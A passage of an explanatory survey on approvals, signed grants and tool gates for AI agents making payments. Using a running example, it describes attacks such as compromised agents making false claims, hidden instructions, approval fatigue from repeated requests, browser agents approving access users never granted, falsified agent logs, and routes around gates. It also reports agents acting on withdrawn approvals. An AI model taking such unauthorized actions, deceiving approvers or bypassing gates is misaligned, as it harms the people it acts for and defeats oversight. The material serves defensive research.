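| uAgents | Sender's signature and intended receiver | 702 |
| Signed web requests (RFC 9421) | Sender's signature, time and one-time number | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether attached records are in a log | 550 |
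| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | Records that support each claim, and grants | 10 |

All ten messages that PCM wrongly accepted relied on outdated evidence. In five, a test suite had passed but later failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, a file's contents had since changed. The cited events were real, but PCM can prove only that an event happened and can't show that its result still holds.

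PCM rejected 626 of the other false messages and marked 76 as unproven. Ghosh counts those 76 as caught, which is fair if receivers refuse to act on them. A receiver that acted on them would be fooled by 86 false messages, or 12%.

PCM missed two targets that Ghosh had set: accepting no false messages, and proving at least 99% of the honest claims that had independent evidence. It proved 76 of those 78 claims, or 97%. The other two were requests to websites that returned a "not found" error, which PCM treated as if the agent had never reached the site.

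### How much the comparison proves

Ghosh alone designed the protocol, the test and the models of the competing protocols. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that nobody should call a result "verified" without saying who checked it, on what evidence, and how independent they were of whoever did the work. By that standard, the score of 10 out of 712 is Ghosh's own result. Two separately written programs gave the same verdict on all 926 messages, which is good evidence that the rules are clear, but both follow Ghosh's rules.

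The score also comes from a retest. In an earlier round, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including six that used a real approval for a different or smaller action. Before the retest, Ghosh fixed three flaws that this round had exposed and added 47 messages to test the fixes. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but it makes the final score weaker evidence of how PCM would handle deceptions that Ghosh hasn't thought of.

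The comparison makes the other protocols look worse than they are. Plain A2A was never meant to check whether a statement is true, so it was certain to accept all 712 false messages. AP2 records permission to buy things, but 450 of the false messages were about tests, websites or files, and AP2 accepted all of them. It rejected 132 of the 153 false messages about approvals, which matter most to Alice. Ghosh acknowledges that AP2 rejected 63 of these only because the test data lacked values it needs, so it may deserve credit for as few as 69. That is still much better than its overall score suggests. Ghosh also built the six models from published specifications and did not run the protocols' own software.

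The test does support the narrower conclusion that signatures alone don't stop false claims. Combining AP2, SCITT and signed web requests still let through 365 false messages, because none of them requires a record from an independent source that matches the particular claim. That reasoning doesn't depend on the exact mix of messages, and it applies directly to the purchasing agent's statement about Alice.

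### Trusting the signer

With PCM, the payments agent doesn't have to trust the purchasing agent, but everyone has to trust the signer. In the current version, a single key signs the messages, the grants and the log. Anyone who stole the key could forge an approval from Alice, put it in a false log and issue a grant for $9,000, and every check would pass. Outside witnesses can reduce the risk by countersigning the log only if it agrees with what they have already seen. But they don't countersign messages or grants, so the thief could still forge those easily.

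Even so, trusting the signer is safer than trusting every agent. The signer doesn't read invoices or browse supplier websites, and it doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so a hidden instruction can't influence them. A company can also guard one small service more closely than a growing team of agents.

The signer also has to recognise Alice. It records an answer as hers if it comes from the account the company has registered for her. Anyone who takes over that account can approve payments in her name, so it needs at least as much protection as the separate channel an agent might use to ask her directly.

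PCM also doesn't detect when Alice changes her mind. If she approves a payment in the morning and withdraws her approval at noon, the purchasing agent can attach the record of the approval and leave out the withdrawal, because it chooses which records to attach. The payments agent could refuse approvals older than, for example, an hour. That would limit how long a withdrawn approval could be used, but Alice would have to approve more often. For a later version, Ghosh proposes that senders attach every record from their session since the event they cite, with the records linked so that senders can't leave any out. That would reveal a withdrawal recorded in the same session, but not one that Alice had given to another agent.

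## Does a genuine approval cover the action that follows?

Suppose the purchasing agent attaches proof that Alice pressed "approve" on Tuesday morning. The proof is real, but the $9,000 payment could still be wrong. She may have read a misleading description, or the payment she approved may already have gone out. The payment may set off something she never considered, or she may have had no right to approve it. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of these problems but have tested some much more than others.

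### What Alice saw and what the software does

Many agents write their own approval requests, so a compromised purchasing agent could ask a vague question that leaves out the $9,000. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a person who approves such a request has approved only the agent's summary. Designers of hardware wallets for digital currency solved a similar problem with a trusted display, which gets the transaction details directly from the part that signs them.

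European payment rules also tie the approval to the transaction. The payer's authentication code must be linked to the amount and payee shown on the screen, and changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* combines both ideas into a test for agents. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs.

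The paper's own design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), is a tool gate on a separate machine. In Alice's company it would work like this:

1. The payments agent asks the gate to make a payment. The gate writes a complete description of the payment, *d*, in a fixed format and computes its hash, *h* = H(*d*).
2. The gate builds an approval card from *d* and shows it on Alice's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
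3. If Alice agrees, her phone signs a message that commits to *h* and to a number used only once. The private key never leaves the phone.
4. The gate checks the signature and carries out the *d* that it stored, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

If the agent resubmits the payment with a different account, the new hash doesn't match *h* and the gate refuses.

In scripted tests, approvals that named no particular action never stopped an agent from changing the action afterwards, reusing the approval or extending it to another recipient. This is expected, because an approval that doesn't specify an action can't rule out a different one. None of the same attacks worked against ASU.

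The display made a large difference when the agent lied. In 609 test cases with false descriptions, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver received only the agent's text, and 3% when it received ASU's card. But the approver was a simple program that compared this information with the user's task. A second program, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was visible, let through 54% of attacks even with the card, and 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. They tested no people, so the results show that reading the card matters, but not how often Alice would read it.

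The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. In one case, an agent sent a report to the right person and secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved the action when shown the description and rejected it when shown the card. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, but most of those refusals were over placeholder text used instead of real documents. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

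A formal analysis confirmed that, under stated assumptions, ASU ties each approval to one action and allows it to be used only once. The analysis has to assume that the page on Alice's phone accurately shows what she is approving, because the part of the phone that signs doesn't display what it is signing. In tests, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But no test compromised that display, so the comparison didn't cover the main reason for using a second device.

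Common agent frameworks often lack this binding. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which the researchers could measure it, three, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, executed only what the user had approved, one did so partly, and four, including LangGraph, let the action change after approval. In a test of MCP's form for asking users a question, the user saw the same wording for a request to pay 10 to one account and a request to pay 10,000 to another, because the tool's server had written the text.

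Alice's payment is easy to display because it has an amount, an account and a few other details, but computer commands are harder to display. Weng's prototype tries to work out what a command would do and labels it "uninspectable" when it can't. It passed 10.0% of 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary programs without a warning, and labelled 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use uninspectable. Both figures depend on a list of trusted programs. Adding programs to the list would reduce interruptions but let more misuse through.

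Weng built the analysis and the binding, but only assumed that an agent can't bypass the checker and can't alter or answer the approval screen. The numbers therefore cover only part of the defence, and nobody has yet shown that all of it works.

### When the agent presses the button

A website may record that Alice approved a request she never saw. If her agent works in a browser where she is signed in, the site can't easily tell the agent's clicks from hers.

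*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, the agent granted access its user had not asked for, either to an outside application or to an outside address that would receive the account's data. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

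Hossen then moved the check to the website. Before the agent started, the site received a list of the access that the task allowed, and it rejected any other request. With this check in place, the site rejected the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, and the action succeeded in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

The gate was almost certain to block the forbidden request, because the list was empty in every attack run. The more informative result is that the agents sent the request all 70 times, so only the site's software stopped it. The test also gave the site a correct list. A real site would have to get its list through a channel that other web pages couldn't influence, and a user who wrote only "finish the setup" would have to be more specific.

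Rejecting the request didn't remove the attacker's influence on the agent. In 49 of the 53 runs where the site refused to give an application access, the agent advised the user in its final report to approve the application. If Alice followed such advice from her own agent, she would grant the access that the gate had blocked.

### An approval that is old or already used

Suppose Alice approved a $5,000 payment to the registered account, and the payments agent has already made it. A second request for the same payment would still match her approval. The gate therefore has to mark the approval as used in the same indivisible step as the payment, as it would update a shared spending limit.

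The gate should also keep that mark outside the agent's saved state. In five of the mechanisms that *Approve What, Exactly?* tested, the mark was part of that state. Restoring an earlier copy made the approval usable again, and the action ran twice. Alice's company should keep the mark with the payment tool, where restoring an agent wouldn't erase it.

An unused approval can also go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that someone approves shortly before the company blocks the vendor. The paper proposes approvals that depend on the state of the business as well as the payment details, so blocking the vendor would cancel the approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls the general problem "stale consent". For example, an approved message to a mailing list reaches different people if the list has changed since the approval.

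*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 published security notices about flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that let a product act beyond what an approval covered. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the product did. In the other five, it had been adequate until something changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

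The proposed remedy is to check authority at the moment the action takes effect. The service must find a single approval that is still in force, covers this exact action and rests on facts that are still true. It must also confirm that any required earlier steps are complete and that nobody has cancelled the task.

An action needs a single justification because parts of different approvals can add up to something nobody approved. Suppose Alice approves version 1 of an invoice, and the supplier then sends version 2 with a new account number. She approves version 2 but withdraws that approval an hour later. A careless gate might check separately whether any approval for this supplier is in force and whether Alice ever approved the current invoice. The version 1 approval would satisfy the first test and the withdrawn version 2 approval would satisfy the second, even though she has no approval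 in force for the current invoice. Santos-Grueiro's check rejects this combination because its parts belong to different approvals.

He also tested whether agents would notice a change by themselves. Their instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized action when nothing outside the model blocked it.

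| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's cybersecurity filter blocked the others. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since they had no way to see some of the changes. But when a status tool was available, only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently, checking after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The stronger models usually stopped when someone told them about the change. Alice can't rely on that if the purchasing agent controls what information reaches the payments agent.

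When the service ran the check, no unauthorized action went through. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

When separate services hold the approvals and the money, a payment can still go through shortly after its approval is withdrawn. The approval service can issue a reservation for one exact payment, and the payment service uses up that reservation when it pays. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the payment could happen up to 32 seconds after Alice withdraws her approval. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate cancellation would require the two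 services to coordinate more closely.

### What an approved step sets off

Alice might approve a $750 software purchase without realising that it starts a subscription. The record of her approval would be accurate and the first payment would match it, but she would not have considered the later charges.

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding agents, where a short command can start a long chain of work. In one example, a user approves installing some software packages, and the installation also runs a script that changes files. The researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran, using six broad types of effect, such as changing a file or using the network. Forty records omitted at least one type that occurred. Knowing what such commands normally do reduced the number to 17, and inspecting the project's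 files reduced it to 13.

The researchers had evidence that someone permitted the action in only eight of these 40 cases, and none of the 40 met their full test for linking a permitted approval to the execution, so the omissions are not proven security failures. The results show that approval records often leave things out, but not how often this leads someone to approve an action they would have refused.

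Better judgement can't make up for missing information. Suppose two purchases have identical records, but one starts a subscription that company policy forbids. A gate that checks only the record must allow both with the same probability *p*. It is then right about the harmless purchase with probability *p* and about the forbidden one with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the gate can't be right every time about both.

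The proposed remedy is to inspect the scripts and settings behind a command, predict its effects, and add them to the record before anyone approves it. In a test on 17 workflows not used to develop the method, this reduced missing effects from 10 to 3. But the accompanying rule required another approval in 17 of 18 planned cases, including nine where the command had no additional type of effect. A stricter rule, tried afterwards, required another approval in only seven cases, but it missed two of the seven cases where the original record was incomplete.

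The method can also miss effects. In a small test with five rewritten versions of a script that used the network, the gate blocked three and allowed two. The method's six types of effect also don't include amounts or recipients, so Alice's company would need its own list, with entries such as "starts a recurring charge" or "changes a supplier's bank details".

### Whether Alice was entitled to approve it

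Now suppose Alice saw the correct amount and account and approved the $9,000. Her company may still require a second signature for new accounts, or may have lowered her approval limit to $5,000 on Monday. Her signature shows that she agreed, but the company's rules determine whether her agreement is enough.

*Same Action, Different Justification* tested whether language models could judge from an action alone whether an approval covered it. The two cases in each pair ended in the same action, but only one had proper authority behind it. Models that saw just the tool, the target and the details of the request scored near zero on cases that depended on the limits of a delegation.

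Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose that the payment software check an official record of authority. The record lists who may act, when, in what role, for what purpose and up to what limit, and how many people must agree. The company keeps old versions so that an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day. An agent may pay without asking while it stays within its delegated limits. A new payee or a larger amount needs approval from a person with separate authority for that payment because, in the paper's words, "approval cannot cure a lack of authority."

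Software may work from a saved copy of the record, but only if the copy is recent enough:

current time − time of the copy ≤ min(limit for this risk, limit set by policy)

Suppose general policy lets the software use a copy of the record for up to 15 minutes, but the limit for a payment at this level of risk is five. A copy that is ten minutes old would then be too old, so the software would have to consult the record again. Under the proposal, a payment to a new account always needs a live check.

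The five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products, and the paper describes the company's own design. It has no evaluation section, so its claims about preventing bad payments remain untested. Existing bank systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, and each would need its own connection. But the basic idea doesn't depend on the product. Alice's company could keep a table of approval limits that its payment tool reads and none of the agents can edit.

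### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already applies some of these ideas to purchases through mandates, which are signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy. When the user is present, they see the cart on a trusted display and sign a mandate for it. For later purchases, they can sign an open mandate that sets conditions, such as permitted merchants and a budget. Alice could sign one for $5,000 with a particular supplier before boarding her plane.

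The tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* support AP2's central mechanism. AP2's reference software rejected every attempt to confuse the amount, redirect a payment or apply a mandate to another payee.

The researchers found two weaknesses around that mechanism. The sample approval card showed a name the merchant chose, but the mandate was tied to the merchant's ID, so two merchants could look the same to Alice. The budget limited total spending only if the developer kept a running total, as with AIP's tokens. The paper attributes both problems to the sample code and to how developers use the software, and notes that AP2's specification already calls for a trusted display.

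It also cites Jiang and colleagues, who formally analysed AP2 and three other payment protocols and found inconsistencies. It cites Aviv and colleagues for the argument that a valid signature on a mandate doesn't guarantee that the purchase is what the user intended. If a compromised agent recommended the wrong supplier, Alice could sign a valid mandate for that supplier.

### The cost of asking

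If each approval covers only one exact action, users get more requests, which raises the risk of the reflexive approvals that Reid and colleagues warn about. There is little evidence about real users of agents. The blog tianpan.co (2026) reports a figure published by Anthropic, that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. According to the blog, Anthropic linked this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

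The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. If 95% of the requests were harmless, careful users would also approve about 95%. To measure inattention, someone would have to mix in requests that users should refuse and count how many of those they approve.

Without such data, *Approve What, Exactly?* modelled an approver who grew more careless with each request. Under its middle assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked for approval of every action, and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31%, mostly through actions that no longer required approval. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumptions, so Alice can't use the model to choose one. The results do suggest that asking less often helps only if the system still asks about the dangerous actions.

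A compromised agent can also create fatigue deliberately by sending one request after another. Suppose Alice has a 10% chance of approving each false request, independently of the others. After ten false requests, the chance that she has approved at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the gate blocks the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. ASU includes such a block, along with limits on how many requests an agent can send. In the researchers' simulations, these limits reduced the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%. None of the seven frameworks in which they could measure this had any limit.

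Existing products try to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, that run freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Other products let users permanently approve a type of action.

A standing approval saves time but makes each decision more consequential. ASU lets users tick a box to allow similar actions within signed limits. In one simulation, this reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the card but sometimes missed details. When the approver accepted 30% of cards without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered the actions that followed.

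## What can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

Alice may approve something carelessly, and other agents may deceive hers, but a tool gate can still enforce some rules whatever the agents believe. To work out which ones, Zhu and colleagues describe a team of agents by three separate structures:

- **Communication:** who can deliver a message to whom.
- **Authorization:** for each protected action *x*, a list *Q*ₓ of qualified sets of signers. The signatures of everyone in any one set are enough to authorize *x*.
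- **Execution:** who can ask a tool to carry out *x*, and whether the tool checks a proof first.

In Alice's company, the purchasing agent can send messages to the payments agent, which can ask the payment tool for a transfer. Alice is the only qualified signer for a payment, so neither agent can authorize one.

A proof π consists of signed statements. If *S*(π) is the set of different people whose signatures in it are genuine, the gate accepts the proof when three conditions hold:

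Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and *Q* ⊆ *S*(π) for some *Q* in *Q*ₓ

Bind means the statements match the requested action, including its object and scope. Fresh means they are within their time limits. The last condition requires the signers to include every member of at least one qualified set, and two signatures from the same person count as one.

### The authority cut

The authority cut is the smallest number of independent signers an attacker must compromise before a false claim can satisfy the approval rule. It equals the size of the smallest qualified set:

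κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, over all *Q* in *Q*ₓ

If Alice alone can approve a payment, the only qualified set is {Alice}, so the cut is one. If any two of the managers Alice, Ben and Carol can approve it, the qualified sets are {Alice, Ben}, {Alice, Carol} and {Ben, Carol}. Each has two members, so the cut is two.

An emergency rule can undo this. If the company also lets the chief executive approve payments alone, the cut falls back to one, because an attacker can use whichever set is easiest. The number of agents that pass on the claim makes no difference, unlike in the bounds for unsigned messages.

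The cut depends on three demanding assumptions: nobody can forge or share a credential, a different person controls each one, and honest signers don't sign unsupported false claims. If one administrator can reset all three managers' keys, an attacker needs to compromise only that administrator. If Ben signs whatever Alice has signed, an attacker can get both signatures by deceiving Alice, without stealing a key.

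### What the models requested

Zhu and colleagues tested the three structures in separate experiments with four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task had two versions with the same claim, which was true in one and false in the other. Nothing in the model's input distinguished the versions, so a large difference in results between them would have been surprising. The experiments mainly measured what made a model more likely to act.

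In one experiment with 24 tasks, messages came with signs that the sender had been authenticated and held delegated authority. When the claims were false, these signs raised the rate at which models chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. The rate rose about as much when the claims were true, to within 4.2 points. The signs made the models rely more on the claims but no better at picking out the true ones. Because the signs of identity and authority appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them had the effect.

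A second experiment varied the signs separately on 60 other tasks. The table gives the percentage of false claims on which the model chose the protected action. The figures for true claims were within seven percentage points of those for false claims.

| What accompanied the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 98 |
| Wording that asserted authority | 0 | 50 | 98 |
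| A verified identity | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Outdated or out-of-scope evidence | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Irrelevant metadata in the same format | 0 | 83 | 95 |

Nemotron's last figure is the strangest, because the metadata assigned no authority and was meant as a neutral comparison, yet Nemotron acted much more often with it. This makes it hard to attribute the drop from 50% to zero to the verified identity, since Nemotron may have been responding to some other detail of the text. Alice couldn't predict from these results how her payments agent would respond to a signature it read about in a message.

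The route a message took mattered less than its wording. When the researchers changed the route but kept the final text the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a difference of at least ten points, their standard for a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons did, but no effect appeared in more than two models. A company that rearranges its agents may therefore change its results mainly by changing what the last agent reads.

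### Requests and payments

The researchers also varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers. The next table shows how often, as a percentage, two of the models requested the protected action based on a false claim. It counts requests, not completed actions.

| Model | Signing rule | Authority cut | No signer compromised | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | One signer | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
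| Claude | Two required signers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude | Any two of three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nemotron | One signer | 1 | 50 | 67 | 73 |
| Nemotron | Two required signers | 2 | 50 | 63 | 70 |
| Nemotron | Any two of three | 2 | 40 | 47 | 73 |

Claude requested the action only when enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof of the false claim. Nemotron often requested it even when no such proof could exist. The authority cut limits which proofs an attacker can construct, but a model can still request the action without one.

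Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims. It was refusing nearly everything, which is why its 3% looks like the best result in the last column.

In a separate experiment with 48 tasks, the models received false claims with invalid proofs, and a tool gate checked each request. GPT-5.4 requested the action in 0.8% of trials, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The gate blocked every request, which was certain in advance because the researchers built it to reject invalid proofs and gave the models no way around it. The request rates are more informative because they show how often each model would have relied on the gate.

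After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the correct record and another turn. In all 257 cases, it then chose a safe next step, such as seeking confirmation, though this doesn't show that the models could have found the error alone. The result suggests that when Alice's gate refuses the $9,000, it could usefully tell the payments agent what her current grant permits.

Reusing an outdated proof was the only one of ten kinds of faulty proof that made at least three models much less likely to request the action. This may be because a model can read the old date in the text.

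The gate also fails when enough signers are compromised. In the last experiment, which had 80 tasks, Llama and the gate carried out false claims in 0% of cases when too few signers were compromised and in 100% when enough were. The compromised signers were qualified and their signatures were genuine, so the gate had no basis for refusing.

The jump from 0% to 100% is partly due to how the researchers chose the model. Claude and Nemotron also took part in pilot runs but failed behavioral checks, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge could exclude a model for being cautious. All the tasks were artificial and narrow, and an experiment meant to combine all three structures failed its validity checks. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such failures occur in real companies. The conclusion about compromised signers is more reliable because it follows from how the gate works.

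### Nobody else can sign for Alice

If Alice's private key is safe and nobody can forge signatures under the scheme she uses, no agent can produce an approval in her name that passes the gate, although the purchasing agent can still lie about her in its messages.

The assumption about forgery is well supported for established schemes, but researchers have to keep testing it. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed.

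A signature also protects a text only against changes made after signing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied teams in which one model turned a user's request into a list of requirements, each with a quotation from the request and a rule that software could check. Software signed the list and later compared the team's final decision with it. When an attacker altered the list on its way to the other agents, the system with signatures never produced a decision that broke the altered requirement. Without signatures, such decisions were 79 percentage points more common.

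The researchers then corrupted the list before it was signed. The share of runs ending in a decision against the user's requirements rose from 15% to 38% for Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% for gemma-4-12b. Every such decision under attack came with a valid signature on a corrupted list. The models are small, and a stronger one might be harder to mislead, but Alice would still need to review any grant a model drafted for her.

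### No agent can widen her grant

If a gate enforces attenuation at every step, no single payment can exceed what Alice granted, however long the chain is. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system in which cancelling a grant also cancels every later one.

Zheng and Yang (2026) prove in *CONTINUITY* that if only a verified grant can add authority, no sequence of summaries, stored memories or translations by a model can create authority. If $5,000 has become $9,000 in an agent's memory, the agent may request the larger payment, but the gate will still compare the request with Alice's signed grant.

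Neither result requires the agents to be honest. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states that its proof holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent or the agent is only pretending to cooperate. But the proof covers only actions that pass through a correct, uncompromised gate. Zheng and Yang show that a single path around the gate voids their guarantee for every action that can take that path. If the purchasing agent also has a company credit card, Alice's signed limit on bank transfers won't restrict what it charges to the card. The broker that confined a compromised sub-agent to its delegated task depends on the same condition.

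A product's settings may not show whether such a path exists. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines 599 possible outcomes in coding agents, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies the smallest group that could bring about each one. That group is the authority cut of the system as it actually runs, counting every route. In the two modes of OpenAI's Codex that review the agent's requests, 279 of 597 achievable outcomes needed two parties. In its Full Access mode, the agent could bring about every outcome alone.

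OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. Because other routes remained open, this mode allowed the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode, and one party could cause each of them alone. Adding a second agent raises the cut only if the action needs both agents. If the second agent can act alone, it gives an attacker another target. Even a required second party may not be fully independent. In one of the two Codex modes with review, the reviewer is itself a language model, which the same hidden instruction might fool.

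The guarantee also assumes that Alice's first grant was right. In tests of DelegateGuard, none of 45 attacks succeeded when the first grant permitted only what the task needed. When it also permitted one extra destination for data, added for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, although the gate worked correctly in both cases.

### Someone can trace the payment afterwards

If the gate accurately records every grant and payment, an investigator can trace the $9,000 back through each agent to the person who signed first.

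Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. This doesn't help if the software writes false entries to begin with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check. A second log, kept by a separate process that recorded traffic between the software and the model, exposed all 28.

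In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules beforehand. Comparing records with the second log revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. But whoever runs the second log could rewrite it too. For the 84 clean runs, the researchers checked the second log against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

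*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose the purchasing agent's log lists three payments, all with valid approvals. Those may be the only payments, or the agent may have made a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures would be identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can confirm that Alice approved every payment.

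The claim is easier to disprove. A single $9,000 payment on the bank statement is enough if a complete record of grants has none that covers it. Alice's company already receives bank statements, which none of its agents writes, so it could compare them with the gate's records every day.

### What no credential can guarantee

A credential can't show that Alice made a good decision. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that the holder of a key signed, which can be done reliably, from proving that a human understood and intended the particular effect, which remains an open problem. More cryptography won't solve that problem, because a signature doesn't record what Alice understood. A genuine signature can also be based on outdated evidence.

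A credential also cannot ensure that an agent uses its authority well. If Alice lets the purchasing agent spend $2,000 with one supplier, the agent can buy $2,000 worth of toner the company doesn't need. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this for data. A gate that checks a message's sender, destination and purpose, but not its content, must treat a harmless message and a stolen secret alike when both use the same permitted channel. In their tests, the remaining leaks all went through public comments on software code, where the agent was allowed to post.

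A monitor that checked message content and blocked anything containing the secret stopped these leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks, because most of those tasks involved sending the same information to someone entitled to it. With DelegateGuard, the agents completed all the tasks, but the secret leaked in 20% of the attacked runs. The researchers recommend combining the two methods, with content checks only where outsiders can see the result.

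False reports can also influence actions that no gate checks. After one about Alice, the payments agent might tell the supplier to expect $9,000, warn colleagues about the wrong person or leave the request out of its summary to her. A gate that requires a proof only for the bank transfer doesn't prevent any of this. A company could put more actions behind the gate, but it can't practically require a signature for every sentence an agent writes.

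### The cost of stricter signing rules

Requiring more signatures makes a false approval harder to obtain, but it can also delay genuine payments. The table compares five rules, assuming that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each manager, that each manager is unreachable 10% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Who must sign | Authority cut | Chance that a false approval can pass | Chance that a payment must wait |
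|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Alice and Ben | 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of Alice, Ben and Carol | 2 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Alice, and either Ben or Carol | 2 | 0.02% | 10.9% |
| Alice, Ben and Carol | 3 | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

On these assumptions, the two-of-three rule is safer than relying on Alice alone and less likely to cause a delay. But Ben and Carol could approve the $9,000 without her, so a valid proof would no longer guarantee that Alice had agreed. If her agreement is essential, the fourth rule makes more sense. It is about 50 times safer than her signature alone and causes a delay only slightly more often.

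The security figures are more fragile because they no longer hold if a single system manages all the keys. Two channels that run through one phone have the same problem.

People will probably take much longer to sign than software takes to check their signatures. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, predicts that the main delay will be waiting for supervisors when an action needs several approvals. Approving routine actions in advance would help, but the paper recommends keeping such approvals narrow and tying the approval of a risky action to that exact action. A company could let the managers sign one grant for a list of specific invoices, which would take them less time than 30 separate requests.

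Adding signers also means interrupting more people. If the gate sends five questions a week to all three managers, they receive 15 between them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention declines with each request, which would make the second signature a weaker check. It also reports that people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a score of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A second manager may therefore refuse a legitimate payment just because they judge risk differently from the first.

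Stricter software has similar drawbacks. In *Signed but Not Safe*, an extra check before signing blocked every bad decision that the planted text had caused, but it also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of ordinary requests with the three models. Correctly completed requests fell by only about 8, 3 and 0 percentage points, so most of the refused requests would not have ended in a correct decision anyway. The result against attacks is a best case, because the researchers built the check's word lists from the same fixed attack texts used to test it.

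*Kairos* (2026) argues that a gate which must immediately allow or refuse an action will wrongly allow some actions or wrongly refuse others when it can't be sure that someone authorized them. The paper proposes holding the action until there is enough evidence to decide. Alice's gate could let routine payments continue but hold the $9,000 until a second manager answered. If the manager refused, the gate would have to tell the payments agent, which might otherwise record the supplier as paid.
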